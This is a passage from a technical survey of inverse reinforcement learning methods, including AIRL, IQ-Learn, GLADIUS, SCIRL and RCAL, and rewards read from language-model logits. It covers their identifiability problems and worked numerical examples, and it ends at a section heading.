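For continuous actions, Levine and Koltun (2012) replaced the integral with one that has a closed form. Their method, in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, assumes deterministic transitions, so a list of actions fixes the whole trajectory. Let R be the total reward of such a list, g its gradient at the recorded actions and H its matrix of second derivatives there. If a quadratic with this gradient and curvature replaces R, the integral of exp(R) is Gaussian, and

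log-likelihood ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π

where n is the number of action coordinates. The first term is zero if the recorded actions are at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second is larger if the peak is sharp, so that small deviations would have been costly. This is a Laplace approximation. It needs derivatives at the demonstration but no planning. A grid for 100 steering decisions with 20 angles each would have 10¹³⁰ cells.

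The approximation ignores rewards far from the demonstrated action. For the driver who avoids an obstacle by steering around −2 or +2, the reward has two equal peaks. At +2, the approximation counts only the nearby peak, so it overstates the log-density by log 2, or 0.69. More seriously, a candidate reward can assign huge values to distant actions without lowering its approximate likelihood. The formula also fails where the reward curves upwards, as it does between the two peaks.

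The method chooses among the rewards that its parameters allow. A shaping term that is zero at the end of the trajectory adds the same amount to the total reward of every action sequence, so it doesn't change g or H.

### Estimating the partition function by sampling

Importance sampling takes distant actions into account. For any sampling distribution q that covers all actions,

Σ_b exp(Q(b)) = E_q[ exp(Q(b)) / q(b) ]

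so an average over random draws estimates the sum. The same formula works for densities and for whole trajectories.

A sampler that rarely draws the actions contributing most to the sum gives poor estimates. Suppose one of 10,000 products has a Q-value of 9.21 and the rest have Q-values of zero. The true sum of exponentiated Q-values is about 20,000, and half of it comes from that one product. A sample of 100 uniform draws misses the product 99 percent of the time, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In the other 1 percent of cases, the estimate is usually about 50 times the true value.

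The ratios multiply over a trajectory. If the steps are independent and the mean square of each step's ratio is 1.1 times its squared mean, then after 100 steps the mean square of the product is about 13,800 times its squared mean. The analyst would need roughly 13,800 trajectories to make the standard error as small as the sum itself.

Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses samples from a fixed policy. Among the trajectory distributions that match the demonstrator's average features, it looks for the one closest to that of a baseline policy. Transition probabilities cancel from the samples' importance weights, so the method needs no transition model. But the baseline is part of the choice model, where it plays the same role as the reference measure λ. In a problem with one state, the recovered reward is log π minus the log of the baseline,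 plus a constant, if the features can represent it.

The best sampler is the softmax policy for the current reward, because every ratio then equals the sum exactly, but finding that policy brings back the planning problem. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves the sampler gradually, alternating between training a policy on the current reward and using that policy's trajectories to update the reward, which can be a neural network. Its weights correct for the sampler, so with enough samples the sampler doesn't affect the answer. The network and its regularisation still determine which compatible reward the method returns.

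### Adversarial training

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), replaces the estimated sum with a classifier. Kang derives it from the trajectory model behind guided cost learning by keeping only the contribution of a single transition. With q(a|s) now the learner's policy, the method repeats three steps:

1. Run q in the environment and collect its transitions.
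2. Train a classifier to separate the agent's transitions from the learner's, with log-odds f(s,a,s′) − log q(a|s), where f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s).
3. Use the log-odds as a reward to improve q, which amounts to maximising f plus the entropy of q.

The classifier never sums over actions, because q already provides normalised probabilities or densities. It can therefore handle thousands of actions, or a continuous action such as a steering angle, if the policy network can.

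If q comes to match the agent, the two sources are indistinguishable. A classifier that can represent the best answer then has log-odds of zero, so f = log π. Kang points out that this only gives the agent's choice probabilities, which ordinary classification also recovers. g is meant to be the reward and h the value function, but when g can depend on the action, any h fits, and g can end up as any compatible reward. A unique answer requires a further assumption, such as a reward that depends only on the state in a suitable environment.

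Random transitions cause another problem, because f depends on the next state that happened to occur and log π does not. AIRL also needs an environment or simulator in which to run the learner, so an analyst who has only Zurcher's records cannot use it. The alternating training can be unstable.

### Fitting Q and reading off the reward

IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) searches over Q-functions. Any Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward

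r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V_Q(s′) | s,a]

where V_Q is the log-sum-exp of Q, so the analyst never has to solve for Q given r. In its simplest version, the method maximises

E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V_Q(s₀)] − κ E[r_Q(s,a)²]/4

where the averages of r_Q weight the agent's visits by the discount factor, s₀ is the starting state and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kang shows that the future values cancel along each path, so the first two terms become the average of Q(s,a) − V_Q(s), which is the average log-probability of the agent's actions. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning. Adding any function of the state to Q then leaves the objective unchanged, so only the penalty determines which reward is recovered.

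As κ approaches zero, that reward converges to the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over discounted visits. If the agent starts from its long-run distribution, this is the reward that Belomestny and colleagues chose. A larger κ also distorts the policy. For a one-off choice in which the agent takes one of two actions with probability 0.8, setting κ = 1 lowers the fitted probability to 0.72.

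With finitely many actions, computing V_Q requires summing over all of them. For continuous actions, the usual solution is to train a second network, an actor q, and replace V_Q(s) with the average of Q(s,a) − log q(a|s) over actions sampled from the actor. This average is the entropy-regularised objective that the softmax policy maximises, so it is lower than V_Q by the KL divergence from q to that policy. If the actor learns to steer only to the right around the obstacle, the average underestimates V_Q by about 0.69.

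### GLADIUS: adding the anchor to the likelihood

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, also fit Q directly, but use an anchor instead of a penalty. Their method, GLADIUS, minimises the average of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = anchor} × ( r(s,a) + γ E[V_Q(s′) | s,a] − Q(s,a) )²

The likelihood term determines the differences between Q-values in a state, but not their overall level. The squared term sets that level and applies only to records of the anchor, whose reward is known. With unlimited data, the minimiser is the agent's own Q-function if the anchor's reward is right.

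The analyst sees only one next state per record, and putting its value directly into the squared error gives the wrong objective. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, so its value has variance 4. Even at the correct Q, the squared error averages 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 instead of zero. Minimising it would favour Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values.

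GLADIUS fixes this with a second network ζ(s,a), which learns the average of V_Q(s′) by regression. Subtracting γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error removes the excess. Training alternates between the two networks, after which Q − γζ gives the reward without a transition model.

Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods on Rust's bus problem and on a version with many more state variables. They also prove that training converges to the right answer if the networks are well-conditioned, which they verify for suitable linear models and for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. The statistical part of the error falls as 1/√N with N records, but the optimisation part falls only as T^(−1/4) with T gradient steps, so making the optimisation part ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many steps.

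These results concern large state spaces. Rust's problem has two actions, and the theory assumes a finite action set. With 10,000 products, each anchor record needs 20,000 scores per gradient step, half for the current state and half for the next. Estimating the sum from a few sampled products would bias its logarithm, a problem that GenPQR's linear regressions don't have.

### Language models: every token is an action

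A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Transitions are deterministic because each new token is added to the end of the text. The vocabulary can be large. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses one with 50,304 tokens. The sum over actions is still easy to compute because the model already computes a score, called a logit, for every token.

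Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, propose reading a reward directly from these logits. They treat the logit f(s,a) as a Q-value and apply IQ-Learn's formula with γ = 1:

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(f(s′,b))

Their justification is a proof that a trained model's logits maximise an inverse reinforcement learning objective. This objective is IQ-Learn's without the penalty, and it equals the likelihood of the training text. The logits are therefore one valid Q-function, but adding any function k(s) of the preceding text gives another and changes each token's reward by k(s) − k(s′). *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that the logits are inherently soft Q-functions, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

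Li, Xu and colleagues accept that behaviour can't reveal the true reward, and limit their theory to comparing responses to the same prompt. The token rewards in a complete response sum to the log-probability of the response plus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate offsets cancel. The prompt's value is the same for every response to it, so the reward ranks those responses by their probability.

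Their experiments don't use this plain sum, however. On two benchmarks they weight the token rewards, and one setting multiplies each successive token's reward by a further 0.95. In a long response, about half of the total weight then falls on the first 14 tokens, and the offsets no longer cancel. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, and k is 10 at every state after the first token of one response and zero elsewhere. The probabilities of both responses stay the same, but that response's score falls by 9.94, which could easily reverse the ranking.

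#### What fixes the offset?

Next-token training doesn't determine the average logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit is that token's predicted probability, minus one if the token came next. These gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary, so the loss doesn't directly push the average logit up or down. The average still drifts because all states share the same network weights. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite earlier work that traces a common shift in the output weights to the Adam optimiser.

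Engineers control the size of the logits for a different reason, which is that rounding errors in large logits can make training unstable. Their remedies also affect the offset:

- Z-loss adds 0.0001 × V(s)² to the loss, where V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the logits. OLMo and Chameleon use it. It pulls V(s) towards zero, and at exactly zero the recovered reward is the log-policy.
- Centring subtracts the average output weight vector from every token's vector. This makes the average logit zero in every state and leaves all probabilities unchanged.
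- Soft-capping, used in Gemma 2, squeezes each logit into a fixed range, such as −30 to 30. It limits the offset without fixing it.

These conventions can give very different rewards for the same token probabilities. In a state where one token has probability 0.99 and the other 50,303 share the rest equally, centred logits give V(s) = 15.43. In a state where all tokens are equally likely, they give 10.83. If the likely token leads from the first state to the second, its reward is −0.01 + 15.43 − 10.83 = 4.59 with centred logits, but −0.01 if V is zero everywhere.

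An analyst could test how much this matters by centring the output weights of a finished model and rescoring the same responses. Any change in the ranking would come from the offset alone. No published reply to Li, Xu and colleagues appears to include this test.

#### How well do these rewards work?

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The method of Li, Xu and colleagues was right 70.2 percent of the time, a negligible lead over the best of four trained reward models, which scored 70.1 percent. The best prompting method with the same language model scored 64.6 percent. On the hard comparisons, Li, Xu and colleagues' method scored 49.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

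Li, Xu and colleagues also used the reward to train a mathematics model, whose average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. With the entropy bonus included, the original model would already be optimal for this reward. Their theory drops the bonus, so the best policy always gives the single most probable response. The improvement may therefore come from concentrating on answers the model already favoured. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the theory treats the training text as near-optimal demonstrations, a strong assumption for text collected from the web.

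*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the offset by using log-probabilities, which do not depend on k. It fine-tunes a model on demonstrations and rewards each token by how much its log-probability has risen since a checkpoint halfway through training. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability counteracts the tendency of raw log-probabilities to favour short responses. In a worked arithmetic answer with a deliberate error, the wrong digit received a low reward. In tests with four base models, further training on this reward improved on the fine-tuned models. The checkpoint serves as a reference measure, so a different checkpoint would give different rewards for the same final model.

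Rewards built from token probabilities may also be less reliable on unfamiliar text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compared these rewards with rewards from a separate output layer on the same language model. The probability-based rewards depended more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalised worse, even with the same training data and loss.

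## What can be recovered from an agent that always takes the best action?

The methods so far use how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always takes the best action provides no such frequencies. If Zurcher replaced every engine at exactly 200,000 miles, we could tell from his records which action he preferred at each mileage, but not how strongly he preferred it.

### Inequalities instead of equations

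Let ℓ(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) be the gap between the best action and action a. It is what the agent would lose by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. Because V(s) is now simply the largest Q-value, the gap is zero for the action the agent takes and never negative for the others. Using the definition of Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = c(s) − γ E[c(s′) | s,a] − ℓ(s,a)

This is the softmax formula with −ℓ(s,a) in place of τ log π(a|s). Softmax behaviour determines that term, but here the analyst can choose any gaps ℓ(s,a) that are zero for the agent's own actions and nonnegative elsewhere. For example, with c = 0, a reward of 0 for the agent's own actions and −1 for all others explains any policy.

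With 100 states and 1,000 actions, an optimal agent's behaviour supplies 99,900 inequalities, where softmax behaviour supplied as many equations.

Ng and Russell derived the inequalities in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R list the rewards of the states, let P_a hold the transition probabilities under action a, and let P_π hold those under the agent's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

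(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's value function, so each inequality requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the agent's action as under a. The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for every action.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, suppose the agent always stays in x and moves out of y. Then V(x) = 2R(x) and V(y) = R(y) + R(x), and both inequalities reduce to R(x) ≥ R(y). Rewards of 1 in x and 0 in y fit, as do 1,000 and 0, 5 and 5, and 0 and 0. Multiplying a compatible reward by a positive number or adding a constant gives another compatible reward. Constant rewards, including zero, fit because they make every policy optimal.

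### Why more actions don't fix the scale

Each extra action adds one inequality per state, but some of these inequalities are redundant. For example, if the agent could also take a gamble that leads to x or y with equal probability, and never did, the analyst would still learn only that R(x) ≥ R(y).

Other inequalities rule out many rewards. Suppose a shopper always buys the medium packet, and the analyst assumes the reward is a multiple of packet size. If the shop sells only small and medium packets, any positive multiple fits. If it also sells large ones, only zero fits, since a positive multiple would make the large packet best and a negative multiple would make the small one best. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a general version for rewards that are linear in known features.

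However many actions are available, the agent's choices cannot determine the scale of the rewards. Every optimality inequality compares a weighted sum of rewards with zero, so doubling all the rewards never violates one.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem geometrically. They represent each inequality as a vector, and a compatible reward must lie within 90 degrees of all of them. They distinguish three cases: some reward makes the policy strictly best, the policy can at most tie for best, or only the zero reward fits. The last case can't arise when rewards depend only on states, because constant rewards satisfy every inequality. At most, the inequalities rule out everything except constant rewards, as they do in the two-state example if the agent always stays where it is, which requires R(x)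 = R(y).

### Continuous actions give equations again

When actions are discrete, a small change in the reward usually leaves the best action the same. When they are continuous, it usually moves the best action slightly, so the agent's choice reveals more. Suppose the reward and the expected next value vary smoothly with the action, and the best action lies inside the permitted range. Then the slope of Q is zero there:

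∂r(s,a)/∂a + γ ∂E[c(s′) | s,a]/∂a = 0 at the agent's action

Each state has one such first-order condition for each coordinate of the action. For a driver, the steering condition means that steering slightly further would change the immediate reward and the discounted future value by equal and opposite amounts.

Consider again the driver who tries to stay in the middle of a lane, with s′ = s + a + noise and γ = 0.5, but suppose that the driver always corrects by exactly −0.5s. Assume that the reward is −αs² − βa². The value function is then −vs² plus a constant, and the first-order condition is

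−2βa − v(s + a) = 0

With a = −0.5s, this gives v = 2β. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives α = 1.5β, so the penalty for being off-centre is 1.5 times the penalty for an equally large correction.

The softmax driver with the same average correction had a reward of −0.375s² − 0.25a², which has the same ratio of coefficients. That driver's corrections had a variance of 1, which determined the scale. When the corrections have no variance, β can be any positive number.

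The ratio itself depends on the assumed formula. The rewards −(a + 0.5s)² and −(a + 0.5s)⁴ also make a correction of −0.5s optimal.

When the chosen action is at the edge of the permitted range, the condition becomes an inequality again. For example, a doctor's decision to give no drug shows only that no positive dose would have been better.

However, the conditions for an optimal agent don't depend on the reference measure λ, because they compare Q-values and contain no density. If a doctor always chooses the best dose, the same rewards are compatible with the doctor's choices whether the analyst measures doses in milligrams or on a logarithmic scale.

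### Choosing a reward by its margin

To pick one reward, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes heuristics that separate the observed policy from other policies as much as possible. As Komanduru and Honorio restate it, the linear programme adds up, over all states, the difference in expected next value between the agent's action and the next-best action. It maximises that total minus a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards. Doubling the reward would double the objective, so the programme also keeps every reward between −R_max and R_max.

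In the two-state example, where the agent stays in x and leaves y, the difference is R(x) − R(y) in both states. If the penalty coefficient is below 2, the programme returns R_max for x and −R_max for y. If it is above 2, the programme returns zero for both. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the size of the reward comes entirely from R_max.

Komanduru and Honorio instead require every difference to be at least 1 and choose the reward with the smallest total absolute value. The minimum of 1 sets the scale, but more than one reward can have the smallest total. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 have the same total as rewards of 0 and −1.

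With enough data on the transitions, the chosen reward provably makes the observed policy optimal in the true environment. The number of samples needed per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. With 100 states and 95 percent confidence, going from 10 to 10,000 actions raises the number per action by about 60 percent, but there are 1,000 times as many actions to sample.

The bound also grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference that a reward of total size 1 can guarantee. Neighbouring steering angles have almost the same consequences, so dividing the range into ever finer steps shrinks this difference towards zero and makes the bound useless.

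### SCIRL: a classifier whose scores are Q-values

An ordinary classifier can learn which action the agent takes, but it ignores where each action leads. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, build the future into the scores. Their method, SCIRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s) of known features of the state. Let ψ(s,a) be the expected discounted total of those features when the agent takes action a and then follows its usual policy. The value of doing so is θ·ψ(s,a), with the same weights θ. The method has three steps:

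1. Estimate ψ(s,a) for each recorded state and every action.
2. Train a classifier with scores θ·ψ(s,a) to pick the agent's action.
3. Report θ·φ(s) as the reward.

If the estimates of ψ are exact and the classifier makes no mistakes, the agent's action has the highest value in every state in the training data, as Ng and Russell's inequalities require.

#### What the margin does

Klein and colleagues use a large-margin loss. The loss on a record is zero if the agent's action outscores every other action by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. They add a penalty of κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

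The zero reward falls short of the required lead by 1 on every record, so it is now penalised. In the two-state example, with one feature per state, the agent's action leads by (θ_x − θ_y)/2 in both states. The smallest weights that give a lead of 1 are 1 for x and −1 for y.

The margin therefore sets the scale, and the penalty selects this reward over others such as 2 and 0. Neither is based on a belief about the agent's reward. Requiring a lead of 2 would double both weights. Raising κ from 0.5 to 1 would halve them, because larger weights would then add more to the penalty than they would remove from the shortfall.

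#### The guarantee

Klein and colleagues bound how far the agent's policy is from optimal under the recovered reward. If ψ is exact, the average loss in value is at most

C_f × 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (classification error) × (largest absolute reward)

where C_f ≥ 1 measures how far other policies can stray from the states in the data. With γ = 0.9 and C_f = 1, the middle factor is 180. No policy can lose more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the classification error is below 11 percent.

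The zero reward satisfies the bound trivially. Klein and colleagues reply that a classifier is very unlikely to return it, because that would amount to guessing, which is wrong 99 percent of the time when there are 100 actions. But their reply addresses only the zero reward, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the recovered reward can be from the agent's own.

#### Actions the agent never takes

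Step 1 needs ψ for actions that don't appear in the records. With a simulator, the analyst can try each action in each recorded state and then follow the agent's policy. For 400 records and 10 runs per action, this takes 20,000 runs if there are five actions and 40 million if there are 10,000.

Without a simulator, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that any other action merely delays the agent by one step, so that ψ(s,a) is γ times its value for the agent's action. The loss on a record then becomes

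max(0, 1 − (1 − γ)v)

where v is the value of following the agent from that state. The number of actions has dropped out, but so has the identity of the action that the agent took. Training simply raises the value of the states that the agent visited. A constant reward of 1 would meet every margin over an endless trajectory, and with one feature per state only the penalty on the weights keeps the reward of unvisited states at zero.

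This version still did well in a simulator of driving on a busy three-lane highway, where the car had five actions. The expert's reward favoured speed and punished collisions and driving off the road. From about 100 recorded steps, SCIRL learned a reward whose best policy drove nearly as well as the expert. That policy did as well as one from an older method that used the full model of the environment and took about 100 times as long to run. An ordinary classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten. Klein and colleagues scored the driving with the expert's true reward but did not compare SCIRL's reward with it.

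#### Adding a regression

Cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning, a successor from 2013, doesn't need ψ. It trains an ordinary score-based classifier, treats the scores q(s,a) as Q-values, and calculates q(s,a) − γq(s′,a′) for each recorded step, where a′ is the agent's next action. It then regresses these numbers on the state and action to get the reward.

These scores only have to rank the agent's action first, unlike GenPQR's log-probabilities. Adding a function of the state to them changes the reward by a shaping term. Multiplying the scores by a constant multiplies the reward, so the scale comes from the classifier's training. If the records contain only the agent's own actions, the regression must extrapolate to all other actions.

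### RCAL: penalising the reward that the scores imply

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, keep the large-margin classifier but change the penalty. Their method, RCAL, adds a multiple of the average of

|q(s,a) − γ max_b q(s′,b)|

over the recorded transitions. If the scores are Q-values, the expression inside the bars estimates the reward, so the method favours scores that imply small rewards, with many of them zero. Belomestny and colleagues' least-squares reward rests on a similar preference for small rewards, but uses squares instead of absolute values.

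Random transitions distort this penalty, just as they would distort GLADIUS's squared term without its correction. In the same example, with γ = 0.9 and a next state worth 0 or 4, even a reward of zero gets a penalty of 1.8. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is stronger than a penalty on the reward itself.

They minimise the loss by boosting, which adds up many small classification trees, so the analyst doesn't have to choose features. The loss isn't convex, and they give no guarantee that the method finds its minimum or performs well.

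In the same highway simulator, RCAL drove better than the plain large-margin classifier. It also beat SCIRL when the data contained only the expert's steps, but this doesn't show that SCIRL's rewards were poor, because the separate algorithm SCIRL needed to turn its reward into a policy didn't converge on so little data. After Piot and colleagues added 100 short trajectories of random driving, the two methods performed about equally well. RCAL used 30 trees and SCIRL used 3,645 features.

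Piot and colleagues also generated 100 random environments with up to 100,000 states and between one and ten actions. RCAL again did best. Its lead over the plain classifier was slight with expert data alone but large when random trajectories were added. The true reward was 1 in a tenth of the states and zero elsewhere, which suits RCAL's bias towards sparse rewards. The results are averaged over all numbers of actions, so they don't show how performance changes as the action set grows.

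For each record, RCAL has to find the highest score among all actions in the current state, and again in the next state. The computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, and if actions are continuous, it requires a search over a range.

### Feasible costs in continuous spaces

When states and actions are both continuous, there are infinitely many inequalities and unknowns. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to a finite problem that a computer can solve. It works with costs (negative rewards) and assumes that states and actions lie in bounded regions and that costs and transitions don't change too abruptly.

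A cost is feasible if some value function makes the gap ℓ(s,a) nonnegative everywhere and zero on average over the agent's discounted visits. It is approximately feasible if some value function makes the gap at least −ε everywhere and at most ε on average. The agent's policy is then within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under that cost, which is 11ε when γ = 0.9 and 101ε when γ = 0.99.

#### The integral condition

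Constant costs are feasible because they make every gap zero. To exclude them, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the integral of the gap over all states and actions to equal 1. (For this to work, the agent's possible starting states must cover the state space.)

The condition fixes the scale, since doubling the cost doubles the integral. But it does not restrict shaping at all, because shaping changes the cost and the value function together without changing the gap. By contrast, a statewise normalisation fixes one number in every state.

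For the driver with reward −1.5βs² − βa², the gap is 2β(a + 0.5s)². Its integral over positions and corrections between −1 and 1 is 10β/3, and setting this to 1 gives β = 0.3. Doubling both ranges makes the integral 16 times as large and β a sixteenth as large, although the driver steers the same way. Here the measure of volume affects only β, the overall scale of the reward.

#### Random constraints

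The algorithm has three steps:

1. Write the cost and the value function as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, such as s², sa and a², and limit the size of the weights.
2. Draw N state-action pairs at random and require ℓ ≥ −ε only at those pairs.
3. Find the weights that make ε as small as possible while keeping the agent's average gap below ε and the integral at 1.

If the smallest ε is still large, the analyst needs more basis functions.

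Random constraints work because, in a convex problem with n unknowns, at most n of the constraints determine the solution. A solution that satisfies thousands of random constraints will probably satisfy most others. With 13 unknowns, about 14,400 pairs are enough for 95 percent confidence that the inequality fails on at most 1 percent of pairs drawn in the same way. The number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the dimension of the states or actions.

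The sample size needed for the stronger guarantee, that the inequality nearly holds everywhere, depends on the dimension. Since the gap can't change abruptly, a large violation at one point implies violations throughout a small ball around it. The sample must be large enough to include a pair from that ball, whose share of the space shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Halving the permitted violation takes about four times as many pairs with one state variable and one action variable, and about 262,000 times as many for a robot arm with 12 state variables and six action variables.

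Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that sampling near the agent's path might scale better, but leave this to future work. They also extend the theorem to the case where the analyst has only recorded trajectories and a simulator that can start from any state and action.

The experiments use one state variable and one action variable, with a quadratic cost. Over 1,000 runs, larger samples were more likely to yield a nearly feasible cost, and the method needed far fewer pairs than the theory requires. The experiments do not test the method with several action variables.

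### Accepting or rejecting a given reward

An analyst can try to describe all the rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour instead of selecting one. Lazzati and colleagues show that this becomes impractical when there are many states, because the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

One proposal is to test candidate rewards one at a time by measuring how much the agent's policy loses under each compared with the best policy. Suppose someone always picks a muffin, and the true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for bad soup. A slightly wrong candidate that gives 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the cake has a loss of 0.01. One that gives −1 to both and 1 to the soup has a loss of 2. Both candidates fail Ng and Russell's inequalities, which don't distinguish between them.

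The test can't detect errors in the rewards for options the agent never takes. A candidate with 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a loss of only 0.01. The zero reward has zero loss, so it always passes.

When Lazzati and colleagues treat every state and action separately, their bounds on the numbers of demonstrations and exploratory episodes grow in proportion to the number of actions. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth for the exploratory episodes. When rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, the bounds depend on the number of features instead, so a larger action set needs no more data if a few features describe all the actions. This advantage disappears if every action needs its own feature. They report no experiments.

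## Can more data or more structure replace a normalisation?

A single agent's choices leave one number per state undetermined, and a normalisation sets that number. Data from a second agent with the same reward can sometimes determine it instead, if that agent discounts the future differently or faces different transitions. A shaping term leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged only when it matches that agent's discount factor and transition law, so a term that has no effect on the first agent's choices will usually change the second's.

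### Two agents with the same reward

Suppose two softmax agents share the reward r but have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition laws P₁ and P₂. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward:

r = log π₁ + c₁ − γ₁P₁c₁

r = log π₂ + c₂ − γ₂P₂c₂

Subtracting one from the other removes r:

(c₁ − γ₁P₁c₁) − (c₂ − γ₂P₂c₂) = log π₂ − log π₁

The right-hand side is known. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, so there are |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. With two actions, there are only as many equations as unknowns, and each further action adds |S| equations.

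Adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if every other change to the reward alters at least one of the policies. Formally, whenever two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy w₁ − γ₁P₁w₁ = w₂ − γ₂P₂w₂ for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant (and then so is the other). If the environments are value-distinguishing, either no reward fits both agents or the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

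In the two-state example, the first agent has γ₁ = 0.5 and stays with probability 0.8 in x and 0.5 in y. Suppose its reward is the one with c(x) = 1 and c(y) = 0, and a second agent with the same reward ignores the future (γ₂ = 0). The second agent stays with probability 0.708 in x and 0.622 in y. In x, the log-odds of staying are 1.386 for the first agent and 0.886 for the second. Only the first agent's log-odds include future value, so the difference of 0.5 must equal 0.5 × (c₁(x) − c₁(y)). So x is worth 1 more than y to the first agent, which determines the reward up to a constant.

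The log-odds in y, 0 and 0.5, give the same difference of 1. If they gave a different number, the agents could not share a reward. A value-distinguishing pair has |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 such checks, or 31 with 10 states and five actions.

These checks can miss a wrong discount factor. If the analyst took γ₁ to be 0.9, both states would imply a difference of 0.556, and the check would pass. But the estimated reward for staying would be 0.53 higher in x than in y, while the true gap is 0.97.

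Cao and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 10 states and five actions, fitting the reward from six random initialisations. With only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, the fit reproduced that policy almost exactly but did not recover the reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fit recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from a small numerical error. The test was favourable because the discount factors were far apart and the policies were exact.

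### Checking the condition

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for the value-distinguishing condition. For each action, the analyst places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, then stacks the results. The condition holds exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In all 100 random environments tested, each with 18 states and five actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35.

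If only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies to requiring that no non-constant function of the next state has, in every state, the same expected value under all actions. Rust's bus model satisfies this condition. Suppose some function had the same expected value after maintenance as after replacement at every mileage. Replacement leads to the same distribution of next states at every mileage, so that expected value would be a constant, k. A bus in the highest mileage interval stays there under maintenance, so the function equals k there. A bus in the interval below either stays or moves up, so the function equals k there too, and so on down to zero miles, which means the function is constant. Data on two superintendents with different, known discount factors and identical buses would therefore identify their shared reward up to a constant.

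Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents can identify the reward if some state variable evolves independently of the actions and of all other variables. Suppose, for example, that cold weather costs the bus company a fixed amount each month. Zurcher can't change the weather, so this cost affects none of his decisions, and watching other superintendents wouldn't reveal it either.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less information than identifying the reward. The existing data are enough if observing an agent in the new environment would add no further information about the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, data from four agents facing different wind distributions did not identify the reward, but the recovered reward still produced the optimal policy under a new distribution.

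### The same argument with lines

The driver who keeps to the middle of a lane shows why a change in discount factor can be enough. Write a quadratic reward as a point whose three coordinates are the coefficients of s², sa and a². For the driver with γ = 0.5, the compatible rewards form the line

(−0.125, −0.5, −0.5) + b (0.5, −1, −0.5)

For a discount factor γ, the line has direction (1 − γ, −2γ, −γ). Different discount factors give different directions, so two drivers' lines can cross at most once.

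Suppose the true reward is −0.375s² − 0.25a² and a second driver has γ = 0. Steering only lowers this driver's immediate reward, so the corrections have mean zero and variance 2. The second line is (0, 0, −0.25) + b (1, 0, 0). It meets the first at (−0.375, 0, −0.25), the true reward. Two lines in three dimensions usually don't meet, and if these didn't, no quadratic reward would fit both drivers.

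Cao and colleagues prove that, in this linear-quadratic class, any two different discount factors identify the reward up to a constant. Their result also requires that actions affect the average next state, a condition the printed statement omits. If they did not, a reward proportional to s would not affect either driver's choices.

But a second agent doesn't determine the reference measure. Reweighting λ by h(a) lowers both log-densities by log h(a). This shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so c₁ and c₂ stay the same and the recovered reward still changes by −log h(a). Data from a second doctor therefore wouldn't determine whether to measure doses in milligrams or on a logarithmic scale.

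### How different must the environments be?

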